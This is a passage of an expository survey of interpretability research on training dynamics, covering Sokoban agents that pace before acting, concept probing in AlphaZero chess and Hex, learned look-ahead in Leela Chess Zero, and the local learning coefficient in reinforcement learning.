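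They used a probe for box directions to see what was happening to the plan. They paired each step in a cycle with a step from another episode at the same time step but outside any cycle, because plans tend to be worse early in a level whatever the agent is doing. On hard levels they found:

| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the decoded plan (at the cycle's start, or at the matched step) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
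| Gain in F1 per step (percentage points) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth in plan length per step (squares) | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves while it paces. Taufeeque and colleagues also emphasise that plans improve faster in cycles than outside them. This seems to be mostly because plans in cycles start out worse. In cycles, a plan with an F1 of 51.1 per cent gains 0.96 points per step, which is 2.0 per cent of the 48.9 points it has left to gain. Outside them, a plan at 68.1 per cent gains 0.60 points per step, which is 1.9 per cent of the remaining 31.9. A step spent pacing therefore closes about the same share of the gap as any other step. Pacing helps the agent by giving it those steps before it has pushed anything.

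The cycles might also reflect indecision. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one box beside its target and two equally good routes to the box. The agent went right for three steps, turned round, and went left. This meets their definition of a cycle but does not look like a purposeful pause.

To test whether the pacing was deliberate or accidental, they trained new networks with an added no-op action, which leaves the agent where it is. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the network. They trained for 800 million transitions, from three random starts for each no-op penalty. The smaller the penalty, the more the agents used the no-op. The total number of steps per episode spent either in cycles or on no-ops stayed about the same, with a slight decrease. The agents were replacing circular walks with standing still,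 which suggests that they had been walking in circles for the delay rather than the movement.

It may seem odd that agents didn't wait longer when waiting cost half as much. Discounting probably explains this. If the return from the present position is worth V and the agent waits one step at a price of c without gaining anything, it ends up with −c + γV, so the wait costs

c + (1 − γ)V

With γ = 0.97 and V = 5 (a made-up but plausible value), the loss from waiting one step is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 at the full penalty and 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 at the lowest. Most of that loss comes from every later reward arriving a step later, which the experiment didn't change.

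The retraining doesn't fully rule out indecision, since an undecided agent could also stand still. The original network doesn't seem to keep track of whether it is pacing. A probe for "currently in a cycle" had an F1 of only 31.0 per cent, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. So the agent may have no separate rule for when to wait, and perhaps it just doesn't start pushing until one route is strong enough. This makes little difference to the thinking-step test, because either way the agent gets extra ticks before its first push without any help from researchers.

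Learned pacing would reduce the measured benefit of thinking steps. In another invented example, 10 of 100 levels require more than the usual three ticks before the first move. An agent that always starts pushing at once fails all 10 unaided but solves them with thinking steps, a benefit of 10 points. If training then teaches it to pace on eight of them, it solves those eight unaided and the benefit falls to 2 points, even though the agent can plan as well as before and is using that ability better.

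Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that this is partly why the benefit declines on medium levels. They speculate that as training goes on, the agent's heuristics improve, so fewer levels require thinking, and the agent gets better at recognising when to pace. They measured cycles in agents that had finished training, so they can't tell from these measurements whether pacing became better targeted while the benefit was falling.

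Pacing could affect Bush and colleagues' results as well. Their agent could choose not to move throughout training, and the penalty for each step was only 0.01. By the formula above, with the same made-up V, a wait would reduce its return by 0.16, about a third less than the 0.25 for the other group's agent. It therefore had somewhat more reason to learn to wait. They don't report how often it did. If it learned this within the first 50 million transitions, the unaided solve rates at some of their checkpoints already include thinking time that the agent gained by waiting.

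Researchers could test whether pacing explains the decline using only saved checkpoints. They could collect the medium levels that the agent at 70 million transitions solves only with thinking steps, then run later checkpoints on them without those steps. If the later checkpoints pace first and then solve the levels, the agent has learned to take the time it needs. If they make the right push immediately, either the agent now plans fast enough to finish in three ticks, or it has learned a heuristic that makes planning unnecessary on those levels. Decoding the plan at the third tick would help distinguish these two cases, since a fast planner should already have the rest of the route in place.

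## When chess and Hex networks learn concepts, and when they use them

The Sokoban agents learn from reward alone and never see an example of planning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by playing against itself, trains its network to imitate the results of an explicit search, so finding concepts and look-ahead in it is less surprising. But it is easier to tell when a concept emerges during training in chess and Hex, because researchers can label the concept from the position alone, and the labels stay the same while the network changes.

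### Learning from a search

Like the Sokoban agents, AlphaZero's network produces a policy **p** and a value v, which here estimates the result of the game. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that have a high policy probability or have led to good values. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it, and the search passes the value back to the moves that led there. In chess, the program runs 800 simulations and picks its move according to how often the search visited each possible move.

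The visit counts, scaled to sum to one, become the policy's target **π**, and the result of the game, z, becomes the value's target. Training reduces

(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where the last term keeps the weights θ small. Suppose the policy gives a sacrifice a probability of 0.1, but the search spends 400 of its 800 simulations on it because the positions that follow look good. The target is then 0.5, and training moves the policy towards it. The next search starts from this better guess.

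The network therefore has to reproduce in a single pass the result of a search that looked several moves ahead. It could do this by looking ahead internally, or by learning which kinds of move searches tend to select in each kind of position.

### Chess concepts by training step and layer

Two groups working at about the same time seem to have made the first detailed measurements of when such a network acquires human concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained a chess network for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every thousand. Each step is one weight update on 4,096 positions, so these timings can't be compared directly with the Sokoban timings, which are measured in transitions. The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 for the whole board.

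The researchers defined a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number. For example, whether the player has both bishops is a concept with the value 0 or 1. Other concepts, such as mobility, king safety and threats, are scores that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, computes from handwritten rules. The researchers also added 116 concepts of their own, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

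For each concept, block and checkpoint, they trained a probe on positions from human games, usually 100,000 of them. For the numerical concepts, the probe's weights w and bias b minimise

mean squared error + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. The researchers plotted the probe's score, R² for numerical concepts, against training step and block together, and called the result a what-when-where plot.

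Every checkpoint gets the same positions and labels, so changes in behaviour can't distort these curves as they might the Sokoban ones. But fixed positions bring a different bias. The network learns first from random games and then from weak ones, which look little like the games between strong humans used in the test. It might represent mobility well in its training positions but badly in the test positions, and the concept would then seem to emerge later than it did.

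The penalty also affects what counts as emergence. The difference between the two players' piece counts is a weighted sum of the network's inputs, so an ordinary linear probe could read it off the raw board even before the network was trained. The sparse probe could predict it only after training, once the network encoded it in a few activations.

Probe scores for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, 3.2 per cent of the way through the run. McGrath and colleagues do not report separate timings for mobility, king safety and threats. Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score, which combines all its judgements of a position. Their accuracy began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps, passed an R² of 0.75 in the middle blocks by 64,000, and levelled off at about 128,000. The researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth at 100,000 steps, which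 may partly explain the levelling off.

The results also depend on which block is probed. In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and for material imbalance (Stockfish's adjustment for combinations of pieces) peak in an early block and then fall sharply. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A researcher who probed only the last block could easily conclude that the network had never learned these concepts.

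### When the concepts affect the value and the play

A second measurement comes closer to use. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's own value output from the concepts c, with

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

and refitted the weights at each checkpoint. If king safety has a large weight, then the network prefers positions with safer kings when the other concepts are equal. This is still a correlation. The network might be responding to something that usually accompanies a safe king.

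Material began to receive weight at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps onward, about when probes began to find many of the concepts. (Elsewhere, the paper describes mobility as entering gradually between 10,000 and 30,000 steps.) Space, a measure of territory, came late, and its weight stayed small. In a separate fit on piece counts alone, after 128,000 steps the weights for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens approached their conventional values in chess.

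The network's play changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy spread its probability almost evenly over all 20 possible first moves. It then shifted quickly to the standard ones. Moving the king's pawn two squares (1.e4) went from one option among many to a fully established choice within about 10,000 steps. Black's four most common replies to 1.e4 together rose from 20 per cent of the probability, the share they would get from an even spread over 20 moves, to 80 per cent by 60,000 steps.

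The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's co-authors, compared checkpoints by studying 100 games from each pairing before he saw the other results. His impressions fit the measurements quite well:

| Training steps | Probes | Weights in the value function | Kramnik's judgement of the play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Stockfish's total score hard to predict, but about to improve | Material begins to count | Crude grasp of material |
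| 32,000 | Many concepts begin to rise | King safety, threats and mobility begin to count | Solid grasp of material |
| 64,000 | Total score above 0.75 in middle blocks | | Better king safety, somewhat stronger in every respect |
| 128,000 | Total score levels off | Piece values close to conventional ones | Much better sense of which attacks will work |

In this table, the networks appear to encode concepts and start using them at the same time, but the rows are too far apart to rule out a gap. The step counts the researchers report double from row to row, so if a concept became decodable at 20,000 steps and began to affect the value at 30,000, both events would appear in the second row. The researchers saved a checkpoint every thousand steps, which is often enough to separate the two.

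The network does seem to learn material first and basic opening knowledge later. Kramnik also thought that it learned tactics before slower positional play. McGrath and colleagues tested this by playing 1,000 games between neighbouring checkpoints from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the network gained an estimated 365 rating points in tactical openings and 343 in quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000, it gained 152 and 123. They call this circumstantial evidence, but it may be even weaker than that, because quiet openings led to far more draws, and draws make the stronger player's advantage look smaller.

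The chess results are better supported than the Sokoban ones in one respect, because the researchers repeated the probing on a second training run and found that the concepts developed very similarly. The moves the network learned to prefer were less consistent across runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs ended up giving one reply about 90 per cent of the probability, and the other two strongly preferred a different reply.

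However, these dates are specific to this training setup. The program replaced the network that generated its games with a newer one every thousand steps, and McGrath and colleagues expect that replacing it more or less often would change when openings appear.

### A concept in Hex

Hex is a simpler game than chess, and its concepts come with an obvious right move. Two players take turns filling six-sided cells. Black tries to connect the top of the board to the bottom, and White tries to connect left to right. Pieces never move, and there are no draws.

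The most basic concept is the bridge. In this position on a three-by-three board, each row is shifted half a cell to the right, and it is White's turn:

```
.   B   .
  x   y   .
    B   .   W
```

The two black pieces (B) don't touch, but they share two empty neighbours, x and y. If White plays one, Black can play the other and connect top to bottom. Black has in effect already won, provided that Black recognises the bridge and replies correctly.

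In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied nine such concepts in an AlphaZero-style agent that another researcher had trained on a nine-by-nine board. Its network has eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search visits only 64 nodes per move. Seven of the concepts are positive, meaning that a player can use them to decide where to play. The other two are negative. One is the dead cell, an empty cell that can't affect the result no matter who fills it, so playing there wastes a move.

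They also distinguished two settings for each concept. A bridge is short-term if completing it wins the game, as on the small board above, where the black pieces touch the top and bottom edges. It is long-term if it is useful but doesn't decide the game, as when the same two pieces are in the middle of a larger board, unconnected to the edges.

For the probing tests, the researchers generated about 2,500 boards per concept. The probes had to detect whether a board contained the concept's pattern, so the boards without it had the same number of pieces, with the pattern's pieces scattered at random. The researchers then rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserves all the information but destroys the geometry of Hex, and trained probes on the network's activations for these scrambled boards too. They measured selectivity as the difference in accuracy between normal and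 scrambled boards.

The behavioural tests check whether the agent can use the concept. On each of the 100 boards per concept, the opponent attacks the pattern, and the agent loses unless it replies correctly. In the small example, White plays x and the agent must play y. The researchers extended the opponent's chain up to the edge of the pattern so that any other move would lose. For the negative concepts, the agent passes if it never fills the useless cells for the rest of the game.

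The forced positions are necessary because, without the threat of losing, the agent could ignore a bridge even if it represents the concept. AlphaZero is rewarded only for winning, with no discount for delay, so it isn't rewarded for winning quickly. In one late position with several ways to finish, almost every move had a value above 0.98, and the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

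### Which came first in Hex

The agent began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training, and it passed the bridge test reliably from about 60 per cent of the way through. By the end, it could use all the positive concepts to win. Moves chosen by the search improved before moves chosen by the policy alone.

In Hex, agents seem to use a concept before their networks encode it. Lovering and colleagues found the first checkpoint at which each measure had risen 5 per cent above its baseline. Behaviour reached that threshold before probe accuracy did, although both settled near the end of training. They conclude that the search discovers a concept first and that the network then learns it by imitating the search.

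That conclusion needs some care, because the search runs the same number of simulations by the same rules at every checkpoint. Only the network that supplies its probabilities and values learns. If the search starts to pass the bridge test halfway through training, the network's outputs must have become more useful by then. Perhaps the value output had become slightly better at distinguishing won positions from lost ones, and this was enough for the search to find the right move long before the network clearly represented bridges. The scores of the correct moves support this reading, since they began to stand out from those of other moves well before the agent passed the tests.

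Strictly speaking, the policy without search can't use a concept before encoding it. The policy computes its move from the activations, so if it reliably responds correctly to an attack on a bridge, the activations must contain information that distinguishes the right response. A probe that fails at that checkpoint has missed this information, perhaps because the network stores it nonlinearly, or because the network encodes "play here" without encoding "this board contains a bridge", which is what the probe tests for.

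The two measures are also hard to compare in time because they start from different baselines. Suppose a pass rate rises linearly from 0 to 100 per cent over ten checkpoints, while a probe's accuracy rises linearly from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 100. The pass rate gains its first 5 points in half a checkpoint, but the probe's accuracy takes a whole one. The behaviour therefore appears to come first, even though the two are developing in step. This effect is probably small, but the time resolution is also coarse, with only 21 checkpoints for the whole run.

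The boards also differ. Every behavioural test shows a chain that is about to win, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could pass all the tests by blocking any nearly complete chain. Blocking probably doesn't fully explain the results, because pass rates differ between concepts, but an agent might learn to block before it learns to tell one pattern from another.

A better comparison would run both tests on the same boards, use the policy without search, and express each measure as a share of its final gain. Even then, we would know only which of the two events came first unless researchers also edited the activations, which this study didn't do.

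### Short-term, long-term and negative concepts

The probes found short-term concepts most clearly in the last layers of the finished network and long-term concepts in the middle layers. Networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues offer two explanations for why short-term concepts appear later. To recognise that a bridge connects both edges, the network has to combine information from the whole board, which may take more layers. Short-term concepts also determine the next move directly, so the network may build them close to its output. Long-term concepts had slightly lower selectivity, but the network clearly encoded them.

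For the negative concepts, the agent still played useless moves in a quarter of the tests at the end of training, and the probes scored lower than for most other concepts. A wasted move doesn't change the result of a won game, so training may have done little to reinforce these concepts. An agent can fail a behavioural test because it doesn't recognise a concept or because the concept makes no difference to its reward. Here the low probe scores suggest that the representation is weaker.

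Unlike the chess network, the Hex network did not seem to learn simple things first. Its input is a flat list of cells, so it has to learn which cells are neighbours. The researchers found that its representation of neighbouring cells began to match the real board only about halfway through training, after the first improvements in behaviour, though we might expect this to come before any pattern. They suggest that concepts of different complexity develop in parallel.

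### Look-ahead in Leela

A bridge or a safe king is a feature of the current position, whereas a plan consists of later moves. McGrath and colleagues found a hint of look-ahead in AlphaZero: a probe could detect from its activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Much stronger evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a similar engine. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of a fully trained version with search switched off. This network was trained to predict an earlier model's search results rather than trained on its own games.

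The network is a 15-layer transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

In one of the researchers' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks bad unless the network takes into account the rook move, which is the third move in the sequence. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move before White moves the knight, and its choice of the knight move should depend on that information. The researchers guessed that the information would be in the activations for h4, the square where the rook will land.

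To test this, they used a technique called activation patching. They made a slightly altered version of each puzzle in which Leela prefers a different move, then ran the network on the original puzzle with the activations of one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered version. If the network still finds the right move, the activations they replaced weren't essential to finding it.

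In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching even the most damaging of 61 other squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Those 61 squares excluded the landing squares of White's first two moves and the square altered in the other version of the puzzle.

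They then traced how this information reaches the first move. One head in layer 12, labelled L12H12, often connects the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

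Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. The researchers identified 29 heads that mostly connect squares a rook's move apart, 27 for bishops and 22 for knights. In the example, they would block the rook heads from passing on information from h4, except to the rook's starting square. The network can still use information about the rook's move, but not about what the rook would attack from there. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

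A probe could predict the landing square of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a randomly initialised network.

There is therefore good evidence that the network represents later moves and acts on them, and the rook experiment suggests that it also works out some of their consequences. But the positions were far from typical. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, but we don't know how often it does so in ordinary play.

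### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. In a puzzle labelled 112, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

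The mechanism depended heavily on the type of puzzle. L12H12 was important in 112 puzzles, especially those that end in checkmate, but mattered much less in other types. In 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect. In longer puzzles, L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move, and it responded to the same pattern of landing squares whether the pattern occurred early or late in the line. The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of how far ahead Leela looks, since probes predicted that move's landing square better on Leela than on a random network, but not well.

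Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles in which two lines have good first moves and Leela gives those moves roughly equal probability. Patching the landing square of either line's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. The network therefore represents later moves from both lines at once, and those moves support the first move of their own line.

It remains unclear whether this is search in the sense used for the Sokoban agents. Leela has two candidate plans and ends up with one, but the experiment doesn't show that it computes an outcome for each and compares the outcomes. Cruz is more cautious, and says the results can't show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. A head that responds to captures on one square followed by a move to another could be doing either.

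### When the network finds the move and plays another

One concern in the Hex study was that agents might use a concept before researchers could find it in the network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows the opposite case in Leela, which can compute the winning move and then discard it.

The logit lens is a technique that takes the activations after an intermediate layer, skips the attention and feed-forward computation in the remaining layers, and passes the result to the policy output. This gives the move the network would play if it stopped there. These truncated networks play sensible chess, and they get stronger as more layers are kept. In a tournament among them, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,082 after the eleventh and 2,268 for the full network, so most of the gain came after the eleventh layer.

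The researchers call a puzzle forgotten when an intermediate layer favors the correct move but the full network plays another. Using Jenner and colleagues' selection criteria, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the full network finds the rest of the winning line when given the first move.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails in these positions and the intermediate layer was correct only by chance. They found the same look-ahead mechanism at work. The landing square of the third move mattered far more than other squares. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved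 puzzles. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention stage, so only the final feed-forward stage could have overturned it.

About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and more than three quarters of the correct moves give check. In 68 per cent of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers used Stockfish's concepts to measure what each layer's preferred moves tend to achieve, and found that early and middle layers favour attack while late layers increasingly favour safety. They infer that the network has learned a general preference for safe moves, which helps it in most games but overrides the look-ahead in these puzzles.

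To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 92.4 per cent of 10,000 general puzzles, up from 88.6 per cent. The same shift recovered 71.7 per cent of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random shifts had much smaller effects.

The recovery is impressive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the override. On the general puzzles, the shift fixed 62.4 per cent of the forgotten ones and also 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had ever solved. It fixed 519 puzzles altogether, and these figures imply that about 45 per cent of them had no solution from an earlier layer to restore. The shift seems to make the network more aggressive in general, which helps on puzzles because so many of them depend on a sacrifice. A preference for safety probably causes many of the errors, but we can't tell how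 many from the 71.7 per cent figure.

The training target does not cause the forgetting. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training data gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so the network would have learned to play the right move if these positions had come up in training. Positions like them are presumably too rare to outweigh a preference that is usually correct.

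All three Leela studies examined finished networks, so we don't know whether look-ahead or the preference for safety developed first in training. But the forgotten puzzles show how a behavioural test could mislead a study of training. If a checkpoint fails a puzzle, it may lack look-ahead, or it may have computed the right move in layer 12 and discarded it in layer 15. Applying the logit lens at each checkpoint, and removing the weight in L12H12 wherever an intermediate layer has the right move, would help distinguish these cases.

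## Finding stages of training without naming concepts

The Sokoban, chess and Hex studies can only date the emergence of concepts that the researchers chose to look for. A probe for Box Push Direction, for example, can't show that an agent has learned a concept nobody labeled. Two recent studies don't need a list of concepts because they calculate a number from each checkpoint and track how it changes. One number describes how the agent's return responds to changes in its weights, and the other describes how its activations vary together.

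### The volume of near-optimal weights

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure of a trained network's complexity. The local learning coefficient measures how precisely someone would have to specify the weights to get nearly the same performance. The number of weights is a poor guide to complexity, because many changes to the weights leave a network's outputs the same.

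Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, adapted the coefficient to reinforcement learning. They start from regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. If R(w) is the expected return of an agent with weights w, and R_max is the highest that any weights can achieve, then

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

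Suppose training has reached weights w* at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the regret. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose regret exceeds that of w* by less than ε. This volume shrinks as the tolerance falls, in the simplest case as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (In general, the formula also has a logarithmic factor.)

With a single weight and G(w) = w², regret is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2). The near-optimal weights form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If G(w) = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4.

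| Tolerance ε | Interval for w² | Interval for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the interval for w² shrinks to a tenth of its length and the interval for w⁴ to only about a third. Lau and colleagues also describe the coefficient λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error, which is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴. When λ is lower, more of the nearby weights work almost as well, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

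For w₁² + w₂², the coefficient is 1, and for d weights that all behave this way it is d/2. A weight that has no effect on regret adds nothing to it. The steepness of the curve doesn't affect the coefficient. The interval for 100w² is one tenth as long as the one for w², but both intervals shrink at the same rate, so λ is still 1/2.

### What the theorem says about policies

Elliott and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised learner. Instead of adjusting one set of weights by gradient steps, this learner spreads probability over all possible weights. After n trajectories, it gives weights w a probability proportional to

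exp(−nG_n(w)) φ(w)

where φ is the probability it started with and G_n(w) is an estimate of the regret of w from those trajectories. The trajectories can come from earlier versions of the agent, in which case the estimate weights each one by how much more or less likely w would have been to produce it.

The theorem describes how much probability ends up near a particular local minimum w₀. The negative logarithm of that probability, apart from a constant shared by all regions, is the free energy:

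F_n = nG_n(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. In the free energy, regret is weighted by n, the amount of data, and complexity only by log n, so complexity matters most when there is little data.

Take two invented policies. The simple one has a regret of 0.3 and a coefficient of 30, and the complex one has a regret of 0.2 and a coefficient of 130. After 1,000 trajectories, the free energies are 0.3 × 1,000 + 30 × 6.9 = 507 and 0.2 × 1,000 + 130 × 6.9 = 1,098, so the learner prefers the simple policy despite its higher regret. After 100,000 trajectories, they are about 30,300 and 21,500, and the preference has reversed. The switch comes at the critical number of trajectories n*, where

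n* / log n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

Here the ratio is 1,000, which gives n* ≈ 9,100. Because probability depends exponentially on free energy, most of the probability moves from one region to the other quite suddenly. Elliott and colleagues therefore predict that regret will drop abruptly between plateaus during reinforcement learning, and that the coefficient will rise at each drop.

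The theorem requires that no possible trajectory returns more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in a game of chance, where a lucky run can beat the best policy's average. At a local minimum that isn't globally optimal, the theorem also needs a condition on the variance of the regret estimates. The policy must be an analytic function of the weights, which excludes networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero). Elliott and colleagues used ReLU units in their experiment, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the agent they trained.

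A larger gap is that real agents, unlike the idealised learner, learn by gradient steps. The researchers leave open how the learner's probabilities relate to the path of gradient training, and they use the theorem only as a source of predictions to test.

### Three policies in a gridworld

In the test environment, the agent controls a mouse in an open room of 11 by 11 squares that contains a piece of cheese. The agent receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches the cheese. If it takes T steps, its return is γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount factor, so shorter paths give a higher return. In the main experiment γ is 0.98, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and on a random square in the rest. The room has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly.

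The agent is a convolutional network with no memory. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that needs no value estimate, for about 8,100 gradient steps. They estimated the coefficient for 25 separately trained agents, at six checkpoints in each phase:

| Phase | What the agent does | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
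| 2b | Heads for the top-left corner, by way of the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

(In phase 2a, which the researchers also defined, the agent heads for the corner and ignores the cheese.)

Regret stays roughly constant within each phase, but between phases it drops sharply while the estimated coefficient rises sharply. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". In the run they illustrate, if training had stopped after 2,000 steps, the agent would have headed for the corner rather than the cheese.

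The stages depend on the training setup. With γ at 0.99 and the cheese in a random place in 60 or 70 per cent of episodes, agents skipped phase 2b and went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. Across the settings the researchers tried, a higher γ delayed the arrival of phase 2b, probably because γ determines how much a wasted step reduces the discounted return.

The theory predicts the direction of these changes much better than their timing. From phase 1 to phase 2b, the mean estimate rises by 98. Even if regret fell by only 0.01, the formula for n* would put the switch at about 114,000 trajectories. Training uses 9,600 trajectories per gradient step, so the switch should come after about 12 steps. The formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs puts it at about 990 steps. The number of trajectories seen in training therefore can't simply be used as n.

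### How the coefficient is estimated

Nobody can calculate V(ε) for a network with this many weights, so researchers estimate λ by disturbing the weights and measuring how much performance suffers. Starting from a checkpoint w*, the procedure repeatedly adds random noise to the weights. A gradient term pulls them towards lower regret, and a second term pulls them back towards w*. This produces a series of nearby weights w₁, …, w_T, and the estimate is

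λ̂ = nβ × (average regret of w₁, …, w_T − regret of w*)

Elliott and colleagues set nβ to 1,000 and ran five series of 6,000 steps for each checkpoint. That took about five hours of GPU time, longer than the roughly three hours they needed to train an agent.

The estimates are tiny for a network of this size. The layer sizes in the paper imply roughly 200,000 weights, and if every weight behaved like w², the coefficient would be about 100,000.

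But the formula also shows that the estimate is far from the definition, which concerns what happens as the tolerance approaches zero. With nβ at 1,000, a coefficient of 329 means that the disturbances raised regret by 0.329 on average, in a task where the highest possible return is 1. In phase 3, the estimate seems to measure how fragile the policy is under fairly large disturbances.

The estimate also depends on steepness, though the true coefficient does not. Suppose regret rises as hw²/2 along a single weight. With the strength of the pull towards w* at 200, as in this study, accurate sampling would give

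λ̂ = ½ × 1,000h / (1,000h + 200)

The estimate is 0.495 for h = 20 but 0.25 for h = 0.2, although the true coefficient is 1/2 in both cases. It can therefore change when the regret surface becomes flatter or steeper, even if the exponent stays the same.

In every run, the estimate fell gradually within phase 3, while the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network came to represent the same policy in simpler ways. Training may also have moved the weights to a region where regret rises less steeply.

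### Behaviour or representation

Since the coefficient comes from regret, it might only repeat what the regret curve already shows. Elliott and colleagues checked whether the two are linearly related, using the 23 runs that contained all three phases. If they were, the coefficient would rise by the same amount per unit of regret at both transitions, but it did not (p = 0.0001). This rules out a linear relationship, though the coefficient could still be a nonlinear function of regret.

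In a more informative second check, the researchers re-estimated the coefficient using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The phase 2b and phase 3 policies are both optimal on those episodes, so regret is zero in both phases and can't reveal the transition. The coefficient often still spiked or changed slope suddenly at the transition, though the estimates were much noisier. So the weights probably began producing the same behaviour in these episodes in a different way when the agent learned to find the cheese elsewhere. The total size of the weights, by contrast, rose smoothly throughout training.

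Elliott and colleagues defined the phases by the agent's action probabilities. They assigned a checkpoint to a phase if the distance between its probabilities and that phase's policies was at most 15 per cent of the maximum. They didn't probe or edit the activations, so none of the phases is tied to an internal representation. An agent in phase 3 must respond to the position of the cheese, but we don't know how it represents that position or whether the representation appeared before the agent started using it.

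Identifying the phases also required Elliott and colleagues to describe each policy in advance. Only the coefficient curve doesn't depend on these descriptions. They suggest estimating separate coefficients for individual layers, which might show internal changes that don't appear in the policy. Other researchers have used this method to detect attention heads specialising during the training of transformers, but Elliott and colleagues have not yet applied it to their agents.

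The gridworld also provides little evidence about planning. The room has no obstacles, so comparing the positions of the mouse and the cheese is enough to choose every move.

### Causal emergence in the activations

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, measured directly from a network's activations how much the whole predicts about the network's future that the separate parts do not.

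Suppose the activations consist of two parts, each 0 or 1 at random, and the next state depends only on whether they are equal. We can predict the next state from both parts together, but either part alone gives us no information about it. Information that the parts provide only together is called synergistic. Pigozzi and Levin's measure of causal emergence adds the synergistic information about the future of individual parts to the synergistic information about the future of the whole.

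Their networks have a layer of 64 units just before the output. For each episode, the researchers calculated how well each unit's activation predicts the activation of each of the other units one step later. They used these values to split the units into two groups, averaged the activations within each group, and calculated causal emergence from the two averages.

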